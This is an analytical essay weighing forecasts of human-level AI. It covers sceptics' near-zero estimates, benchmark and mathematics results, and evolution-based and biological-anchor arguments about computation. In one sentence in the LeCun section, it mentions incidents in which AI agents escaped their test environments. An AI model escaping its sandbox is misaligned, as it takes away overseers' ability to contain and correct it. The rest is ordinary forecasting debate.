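The evidence on running costs is less direct, because no system yet does nearly all human work. But the brain estimate now looks too high as a guide to how much computation AI needs. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), Epoch AI put the biggest operating site, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. If its chips perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilowatt, the whole site performs about 10²¹ a second, or as many as one to ten human brains by the paper's figures. One copy of a leading language model needs only a tiny fraction of such a site, and these models already do much skilled office work. This supports Christiano's objection for work done on a computer, but it doesn't show how much computation a robot would need to work as a plumber or a nurse.

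AI has learned quickly where feedback is easy to get. METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), reports that in March 2025 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, with a 50% success rate. By November 2026, the best public models could do the same with tasks of up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set. That took 20 months, less time than most people need to become skilled programmers. However, computers can check much of this work automatically, so these results are weak evidence of how quickly AI could learn the job of Sanders's swimming instructor.

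These figures justify raising several entries, but they don't establish by how much. For example, a reader might raise algorithms to 90 per cent, fast learning to 70, running costs to 50, and chips and power to 80. With the other six entries unchanged, the total becomes about 6 per cent. The reader would then have to lower the chance of cheap, capable robots from 60 per cent to about 10 to bring the total back below 1 per cent.

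## From an ability that AI lacks to a near-zero forecast

In the most common argument against human-level AI today, sceptics point to something that people can do and AI cannot, such as learning a new job from a few examples. They add that nobody knows how to give AI this ability, and conclude that human-level AI is far off.

But even if nobody knows how to do something now, somebody may find out soon. To justify a near-zero forecast, a sceptic has to show that AI lacks the ability, that human-level AI requires it, and that nobody will supply it before the forecast date. Most of the debate is about whether AI lacks the ability, but the forecast depends at least as much on how long AI will continue to lack it.

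### The case for less than 0.1 per cent

The forum post, published in October 2025, gives AGI significantly less than a 0.1 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2032. Its author thinks AGI by then is less likely than Jill Stein of the Green Party winning the 2028 presidential election, and is more than 95 per cent confident in the estimate. A companion post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, suggests that the chance might be below 1 in 10,000, and gives less than 0.02 per cent for the end of 2034. The author gives no estimate beyond ten years, and says that AGI might take much more than a century or much less.

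The central reason is that AI learns slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar program reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after studying a large collection of human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The author compares this with an imaginary professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total. That figure is deliberately exaggerated, yet AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much play. If AI needs thousands of times as much experience as people do, it will never get enough to learn most skills. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions because of privacy.

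Systems that learn slowly also cope badly with change. Some leading players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the same few opponents kept playing it and worked out how to beat it, while it learned nothing from them. The author thinks nearly every job involves this kind of change, and scientific research more than most.

Developers hope to make up for slow learning by scaling, which means using more data and computing power. The author cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. Ord calculates that developers of language models would need five times the electricity the world generates in a year to scale it up by as much again as they already have. More computing power would also not solve some research problems, such as how to make models learn from video as well as they now learn from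 text.

The author distrusts most test scores too. People who design tests for language models usually choose tasks that current models can partly solve and that a computer can mark, but much real work can't be marked by a computer. The author prefers evidence from workplaces, and cites a METR study in which programmers were 19 per cent slower with an AI assistant. The post also lists failed predictions, such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's in 2016 that AI would take over radiologists' work by 2021.

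### What the commenters replied

Several commenters doubted that AI has to learn as efficiently as people do. They argued that because AI works faster and costs less, it can get by with cruder methods, just as a plane flies without flapping its wings. The author answered by pointing to self-driving cars, which companies still confine to chosen areas and support with remote staff, even though driving is routine. When a commenter cited safety data published by Waymo, a self-driving car company, the author replied that a parked car is perfectly safe too. Self-driving cars support both sides, because they show that an inefficient learner can do a difficult job, but that engineers may need years to prepare it for each one.

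A commenter who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute objected to the argument about electricity. Nobody has calculated how much computing AGI needs, and better algorithms account for much of the recent progress. Ord's figure applies to only one way of improving models, so it doesn't limit the others. The commenter also cited the 23 per cent chance that experts had supposedly given to rapid progress by 2030, which the institute later corrected to a share of votes. But the commenter's own estimate for the rapid scenario was 2 or 3 per cent, at least 200 times the author's, and the commenter thought AGI was probably 25 years away.

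The author's longest exchange was with a commenter who agreed that language models will not become AGI. The author had written that even if researchers found a better approach soon, they were extremely unlikely to turn it into AGI within seven years. The commenter pointed out that large language models were the subject of only a paper or two in 2018 and could pass doctoral exams seven years later. The commenter added that a new approach would start with much better computers and software, and might already exist in some obscure paper. The commenter would have accepted a forecast of less than 20 per cent, but not one of less than 0.1 per cent.

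The author replied that progress can also be slow. About four decades passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and its breakthrough in image recognition. When asked why they thought seven years was too short, the author offered "just an intuition from observing progress in AI".

That is a weak basis for such an extreme number. The author's 95 per cent confidence leaves a 5 per cent chance that the argument fails. If AGI would then have a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2032, the overall chance is at least 0.5 per cent, five times the author's limit. To keep it below 0.1 per cent, the author would have to give AGI less than a 2 per cent chance even if the argument fails.

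The companion post has a similar problem. Its author writes of learning from video that "we have no idea when it will be solved", which is hard to reconcile with near certainty about 2032.

### Doubts about a method and doubts about a date

The author also cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people took part, two-thirds of them from universities. Of these respondents, 76 per cent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. More than 60 per cent thought that a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, relying heavily on explicit rules and logic. The accompanying report, published in 2025, lists weaknesses of current systems in areas such as long-term planning, causal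 reasoning, continuous learning and memory of particular events.

The 76 per cent were judging a method, not a date. The two beliefs combine like this:

chance of AGI by a date = chance that current methods reach it by then + chance that they do not × chance that something else does

Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that current methods will not produce AGI by 2050, but gives other methods a 10 per cent chance of doing so if current ones fail. Their forecast is about 11 per cent (1 + 9.9). To get near zero, they would have to be just as pessimistic about every method researchers might develop by then.

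Leading critics of language models are usually more hopeful than that about the alternatives. Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in 2024 that there was a 25 per cent chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, though he may have meant the theory rather than a finished machine. LeCun said the same year that his own plan would take at least a decade and probably much longer, and that five to ten years was possible only if everything went well. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, expected that combining neural networks with automatic program writing would produce AGI in about five years.

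The psychologist Gary Marcus has criticised neural networks for nearly 30 years. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus (2025) counted Sutton among those who agreed with him about language models. He also cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just said that AGI was a decade away. Karpathy's estimate supports Marcus's title but contradicts a near-zero forecast for 2050. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2025) noted that many people who reject the idea of imminent AGI still expect it within a couple of decades. It quoted the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who said that even the sceptical view implies "a wild decade or two".

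The forum author regards these estimates as goals rather than forecasts, since researchers need to believe in their own plans. LeCun himself has warned people not to trust anyone who claims to have the secret of AGI, including him. The author adds that Sutton, LeCun, Chollet and the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins favour four different approaches, so at least three must be wrong unless the answer combines their ideas.

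This is a good reason to doubt each plan, but not to dismiss all four together. If at most one can succeed, the chance that one does is the sum of their individual chances. If each has a 2 per cent chance by 2032, the total is 8 per cent. To keep the total below 0.1 per cent, the four would have to average less than 1 in 4,000 each, even if no other approach had any chance.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

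The forum author's criticism of tests had one possible exception, Chollet's ARC-AGI series. The October post also suggested playing a video game they had never seen as a task that language models would fail.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, comes close to that task. It puts an AI system into interactive environments without stating any rules or goal, so the system has to explore, remember and plan (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1 per cent. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's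 *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The two setups scored 30 points apart. A sceptic can plausibly say that the engineers who adapted the setup deserve part of the credit for the perfect score. But if better software around the same model is enough to close the gap, some missing abilities don't require a new kind of AI.

AI scores also rose sharply on ARC-AGI-2, an older test with static puzzles. In October 2025 the forum author noted that the best AI systems scored under 30 per cent on it, while people scored about 100 per cent. The author took this as proof that AI would fail a rigorous Turing test, in which judges question a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Faisal reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. The winning programs can run offline, so they do not depend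 on a company's largest models.

These results answer part of the argument about slow learning. AlphaStar's 60,000 years are the experience a system needed to master a game from the beginning, whereas ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly an already experienced system picks up a new game, which is closer to what a new employee does. AI may still need far more experience than a person before it can learn quickly, but that matters less if developers have to provide the experience only once and can then copy the system. However, developers may have trained their models on many similar puzzles, so a high score does not guarantee that a system would learn as quickly in a hospital or a law firm.

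### Longer tasks and new mathematics

The forum author did not expect AI to improve rapidly at tasks that require it to act on its own over many steps, because no large collection of examples exists for it to learn from. METR's November 2026 report is strong evidence against this. The length of software task that AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which weakens the objection that progress is confined to work a computer can mark. But a 50 per cent success rate is far below the standard the author sets for an AGI, which must get a task right 99.999 per cent of the time if people do.

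The clearest reversal concerns new ideas. In the companion post, from November 2025, the author asked why language models had not produced "one example" of a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a million times more data and computing power would change this. The commenter from the Forecasting Research Institute replied that Claude, Anthropic's model, had raised a clever objection, probably not in the literature, to an idea for a philosophy paper. That claim was hard to check, but better examples soon came from mathematics.

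De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, and that in September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

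During the 2025 exchange, the forum author had said it would count as a novel idea if a language model, asked to read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs, did so. One commenter offered to bet a lot of money that this would happen within two years. It happened after about one year, in October 2026, when OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

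### Gary Marcus on the Riemann proof

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but has not changed his mind and denies that it brings AGI much closer. He gives several reasons, some stronger than others.

He first stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided Claude for months, and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. That may be right about the Riemann hypothesis. However, *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Most of OpenAI's 377 results also needed only one prompt, so expert guidance cannot explain AI's success in mathematics generally.

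Marcus also calls the proof inelegant, at 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this number was a joke and the true length was about 60,000 pages. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. De Toffoli and Duede make the deeper complaint that a proof nobody understands does not give mathematicians what they want from one. This affects how much mathematicians value the proof, but AI still found a correct argument that generations of them had missed.

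His best reason is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Lean can check every step of a model's reasoning, and the model can draw on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean. Medicine, business and robotics have no comparable tools. Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods of this kind would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. Lean is also a symbolic system, so the proof fits the AAAI respondents' view that neural networks need symbolic help. But AI companies provided that help quickly, which makes it harder to argue that a missing symbolic part puts AGI decades away.

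Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little else. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers medical questions.

Much of Marcus's recent criticism is about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argues that unreliable models will not earn enough to justify the investment in them. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that he told a conference in Dubai in December that about 90 per cent of companies investing in AI had seen no return, and that AGI would not arrive in 2027. AGI could still arrive in 2035 even if both claims are true.

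### Yann LeCun on the physical world

LeCun has narrowed his criticism of current AI. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he said that it merely replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026). These two exceptions are large and include the work of building AI. He also expects AI to progress gradually, without a superhuman system suddenly appearing.

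LeCun's main objection is now about the physical world. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports him saying that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training. He expects the next breakthrough to come from world models, the predictive systems his company is building.

In November he supported this with a calculation, which appears in a Chinese report, Yang (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, at about three bytes each. That is up to roughly 100 terabytes, nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

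16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as there is in the text the largest models are trained on. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The amount of raw data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though, because what a child sees hardly changes from one moment to the next, and children born blind still grow up to be intelligent. The calculation also seems to conflict with the forum author's main argument that people learn from thousands of times less experience than AI, since LeCun's child learns from about as much data as a language model. Both can be right, because the forum author counts practice at one game and LeCun counts everything a child sees. But on LeCun's account, part of AI's apparent inefficiency comes from giving it the wrong kind of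 data, which developers can change.

LeCun's lack of worry about AI is not a forecast either. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments resulted from bad design and were entirely preventable. Someone could hold that view and still expect human-level AI next year.

Physical work is the best remaining example of an ability that AI lacks, since no result in mathematics or software shows that a machine can repair a boiler in an unfamiliar house. This gap supports a low forecast only if the definition of human-level AI includes physical work. Learning on the job matters under nearly every definition. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model can keep notes as it works, but notes may be a poor substitute for the skill a person builds over years in a job.

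### Why the same proof moves one reader and not another

Two readers can accept every fact about the Riemann proof and still disagree about what it implies for human-level AI by 2050. They may have different priors, and may also disagree about how surprising the proof would be if human-level AI were still far off.

Suppose both readers think that AI would have had a 30 per cent chance of proving a famous conjecture by now if human-level AI will arrive by 2050. The first thinks that mathematics is a special case, and puts the chance at 20 per cent even if human-level AI will not arrive by then. For this reader the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The second thought that such proofs required general intelligence, and puts the chance at 3 per cent if human-level AI will not arrive by 2050, which makes the ratio 10. The effect on the forecast also depends on the prior:

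| Forecast for 2050 before the proof | After it, with a ratio of 1.5 | After it, with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 71% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 1% |

A reader who starts at 0.1 per cent can treat the proof as strong evidence and still reach only 1 per cent, while one who starts at 20 per cent moves to 71 per cent. Further proofs in mathematics will do little to settle their disagreement, because each adds less evidence than the one before.

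However, the ratio a reader chooses must fit the view being tested. Marcus predicted that checkable fields would benefit most, so he can fairly treat the proof as weak evidence. The forum author cannot do the same, because he or she argued that language models have a fundamental flaw that prevents new ideas. Suppose a sceptic was 90 per cent sure of that flaw, and gave AI a 1 per cent chance of major new proofs by the end of 2026 if the flaw was real and a 50 per cent chance if it was not. After the proofs, the sceptic should be only about 15 per cent sure of the flaw. The forecast for AGI need not rise as sharply, since other abilities may still be missing.

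Sceptics can avoid dismissing each surprising result as expected by saying in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Either, they argue, should make people revise the assumptions behind long timelines. If METR's trend continued from 27 hours, AI would reach tasks of 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about six months, though still with only a 50 per cent success rate. The forum author also proposes a demanding test, in which AI would work as a remote office employee for three months without colleagues realising that it was not a person. Passing it would require reliability and learning on the job, which mathematical proofs do not demonstrate.

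## The argument that evolution's success shows the problem is not too hard

People have every ability that AI still lacks, and those abilities come from evolution, a process without a plan. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that engineers should therefore be able to match them. Intelligence had evolved several times under the constraints of biology, and he thought this should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set his version beside a more formal one that the philosopher David Chalmers published in 2010:

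1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The first statement counts against most claims that human-level AI is impossible, but the argument depends mainly on the second, which gives no date for "before long." Someone who gives human-level AI almost no chance by 2050 could accept all three statements and take "before long" to mean by 2300.

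Moravec's readers doubted the second step from the beginning. He thought human-level AI needed about a million times the processing power of 1976. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, doubts that even a billion times would be enough with the ideas then available. It also suggests that the computers of 1976 could reach human level if someone programmed them well enough. On that view, researchers lacked ideas rather than processing power, and evolution's success doesn't show when people will have those ideas.

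### Two versions of the argument

Engineers might build human-level AI by imitating evolution or by some method of their own. Shulman and Bostrom therefore split Chalmers's argument in two. Their argument from problem difficulty leaves the method open:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
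4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably build it before long.

Their argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that generates many variants of a design, keeps the ones that score best on a test, and repeats the process with variants of those. The added premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. Engineers could then get a comparable result without understanding how intelligence works.

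Both arguments fail if evolution succeeded on Earth only through extraordinary luck, because the second premise would then be false. Luck aside, the argument from problem difficulty rests on its third premise. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this premise requires some optimism about engineers, which has to be supported by evidence from outside biology. A reader who was optimistic enough about engineers would not need the evidence from evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends less on human ingenuity but requires a great deal of computing power, which one can at least try to estimate.

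### Replaying evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom count only the evolution of nervous systems, since an engineer with electricity and computers does not have to reinvent the living cell. Their estimate starts with insects, which make up much of the animal life on land by weight. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵, a deliberately generous figure), together they would have 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Humans add little to the total, since before agriculture the whole human population had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.

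A simple computer model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations to simulate one second of activity. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, so a computer that replayed a billion years in one year would cover all of their history, running 10⁹ times faster than life:

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations a second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second

Models that treat groups of neurons as units may need only about one operation per neuron, while very detailed models need about 10¹⁰. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The top of the range follows from their inputs, but the bottom appears to be an error, because one operation per neuron gives 10³⁴.

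The fastest computer of the day, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations a second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. That would only just reach 10³¹ operations a second, a thousandth of 10³⁴. *Superintelligence reading group 3* separately estimates the gap at 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, even with a budget large enough to rent about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year. After 35 years of steady progress in hardware, the gap would still be between 5 and 15 orders of magnitude.

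An engineer could avoid much of this work, because natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce, and intelligence often doesn't help. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Much selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and a species can get stuck with a design that no small change would improve, even if a larger one would. Engineers could test for intelligence directly, make the tests gradually harder, and stop producing variants they know will fail.

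Shulman and Bostrom write that, for all anyone knows, these savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The operations a second still needed for a one-year replay would then be:

| Saving | Lowest estimate (corrected) | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁴ |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10²⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10²⁴ | 10³⁴ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10⁹ | 10¹⁹ |

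The Colossus 2 data centre performs roughly 10²¹ operations a second. It could replay evolution within a year on any of the estimates if the saving in computation is 25 orders of magnitude, but if the saving is 10 orders of magnitude, it is too slow to do so by a factor of between a thousand and ten trillion. Nobody knows which figure is right, because measuring the saving would require evolving human-level intelligence artificially and counting the operations. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore doesn't support either an early or a late date for human-level AI.

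### Evolution's computation as an upper bound

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, made evolution's total one part of a forecast. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate how much computation this would take with the methods of 2020, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's guide to the report gives these figures:

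| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs up to 17 minutes of experience to tell whether a change has helped | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
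| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

These figures are totals for a whole training run, not rates. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range comes to between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. Cotra's figure is slightly below the bottom of that range. She assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one had no more computing power than a nematode worm. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to check her figure using the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. Their draft gives upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰, which are close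 to Cotra's figure by the standards of this subject.

The evolution anchor is an upper bound on the computation needed. If evolution, which has no foresight, produced the human brain using 10⁴¹ operations, then engineers who can search at least as well should not need more. Cotra combined all the anchors with forecasts of computing prices, budgets and better algorithms. She estimated an 8 per cent chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

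A sceptic might accept the method but insist that AI will need as much computation as evolution used. Training runs in 2026 probably use 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. This estimate starts from the 10²³ that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and applies the growth of 3.6 times a year given in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Evolution's total is at least 10¹⁴ times larger and would take Colossus 2 about three trillion years to perform.

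If spending on a single run rose another thousandfold, and computing prices halved every 2.5 years as Cotra assumed, the largest run in 2050 would use just under 10³³ operations. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the evolution figure about every two years, which would bring it down to 3 × 10³⁶ by then. The run would still be about 4,000 times too small, so a person who was certain of the evolution anchor could reasonably give a very low forecast for 2050. They could not do so for 2100, because the gap could close by then. Cotra allowed computing to become up to a million times cheaper, which would raise the largest run to about 10³⁶ operations, and algorithms to lower the evolution figure to about the same number.

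Few people could justify that certainty, however. If the evolution anchor and the reserve for higher requirements contributed nothing by 2050, Cotra's other anchors must have given an average chance of about 59 per cent to produce her total of 47 per cent. To bring that total below 1 per cent without changing those anchors, the sceptic would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that AI needs at least as much computation as evolution used.

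### Can biology date an invention?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation too differently, and that engineers inventing a program have even less in common with evolution than computers have with brains.

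Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that he had by then moved his forecast for AGI from 2010 to 2040, although some readers of his 1988 book think the 2010 date referred only to hardware.

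Yudkowsky also thought that people could have known in advance that evolution's total was too high an estimate of the computation AI would need. Around 2006 he dismissed someone's estimate of about 10⁴³ operations, though he did not know what more efficient method researchers would find. Replaying evolution appealed to people because it required no idea of how to design a mind. Since knowledge tends to accumulate, researchers were likely to find a less wasteful method, and they did. Modern AI companies train networks by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each number in the network to reduce its errors, whereas evolution has to wait for a useful mutation.

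He doubted that a steady rate of improvement could represent such changes of method. He reckoned that, under Cotra's assumption, someone using 2006 techniques could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power.

Karnofsky replied in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. The comparison with 20 watts does not undermine an upper bound, provided that a replay of evolution would actually work. Yudkowsky's objection does not help a sceptic either, because he was attacking attempts to name a date and considered AGI's eventual arrival one of the few predictable facts about the future. If evolution's total is irrelevant to engineering, nobody can use it to show that AI needs an impossible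 amount of computing power.

Cotra's forecast has so far turned out too slow, as Yudkowsky expected, but he thought a new paradigm would be the reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI has instead kept improving through larger training runs and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. Her main mistake was expecting the combined effect of computing power and algorithms to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it grew about 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030. The evolution anchor contributed little to the error, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled each other out.

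Cotra has revised her own views in the same direction. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts lists her personal estimates as 15 per cent by 2030, 60 per cent by 2050 and 97 per cent by 2100. In January 2026 she published predictions for the coming year, and in March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

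Effective training compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, so a training run in 2026 is equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations at 2020 efficiency. That is more than the lifetime anchor but about a thousand times less than the lowest neural network anchor. Models trained at this scale already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. They may still be far from human level, but it has become harder to believe that reaching it requires another 12 orders of magnitude of compute.

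### Birds, aeroplanes and complicated brains

People often cite the brain's complexity as a reason to expect slow progress in AI. In Quanta Magazine (2025), the neuroscientist Christof Koch calls the brain "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe", and the historian Matthew Cobb points out that real nervous systems are wired quite differently from artificial networks. Neither gives a forecast for AI in the article, but people can easily turn such remarks into one.

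Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence of difficulty, because evolution would have produced a complicated brain even if a simple design worked. Suppose a plain network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for human-level AI. Evolution could hardly have produced that design. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would leave far more time for predators and accidents to kill the child. Compact tricks and ready-made instincts suit an animal better, and evolution can find them easily because selection already acts on millions of individuals in every species. Some of the brain's complexity may also exist to give an animal the right desires rather than to make it more capable, since an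 animal with a powerful but blank mind might never take an interest in reproducing.

The brain is almost as likely to be complicated if human-level AI is easy to build as if it is hard, so its complexity is only weak evidence that human-level AI is hard. If the probabilities were 99 per cent in the easy case and 100 per cent in the hard case, someone who gave human-level AI a 20 per cent chance by some date should lower that only to 19.8 per cent after learning how complicated the brain is.

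Flight is Kokotajlo's main example. In the 1890s a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, including how buzzards soar without flapping and how any bird keeps its balance. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without solving most of these puzzles. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected data on engines and found that their power-to-weight ratio had been rising for decades and reached that of bird muscle at about the time of the first flight. He concludes that the Wrights' insights determined who would invent the aeroplane but not the decade. With much stronger engines, even a crude design would have flown. He thinks extra power makes a working design easier to find, though it is not enough by itself, since a stronger engine would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work. In AI, he thinks larger networks and longer training also make a working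 design easier to find.

One example can't show how often engineers succeed in matching something in nature, and Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence. He would like to see a study of other attempts. Cameras and solar panels, rough counterparts of eyes and leaves, would probably support his argument. But nobody has built a machine that feeds, repairs and reproduces itself as a sparrow does, so a fair sample would include failures.

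He also says that, to make a stronger case, a sceptic who names a feature of the brain that AI lacks must show that human-level AI requires it and that researchers won't work out how to supply it soon after their networks are large enough. His example of a feature that might meet both conditions is the ability to learn quickly. An AI that learned to run a company much more slowly than a person would make many expensive mistakes, and the business might have changed by the time it was ready. If larger networks also failed to learn as quickly as people, there would be good reason to expect a long wait. The forum author who gave AGI less than a 0.1 per cent chance by 2032 argued in detail that the first condition holds, but supported the second mainly with an intuition.

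### From "evolution did it" to "engineers will soon"

Shulman argues in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that evolution's success at producing something sets an upper limit on how difficult it is, and that people may find it far easier. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that people managed but that were hard for evolution. People can use theory and plan several steps ahead, whereas evolution mostly explores small changes to what already exists. But people have less time and fewer resources, and Shulman notes that their advantage may vary from one problem to another. Fission is a favourable case because physicists knew from theory what to build, and no comparable theory of intelligence exists.

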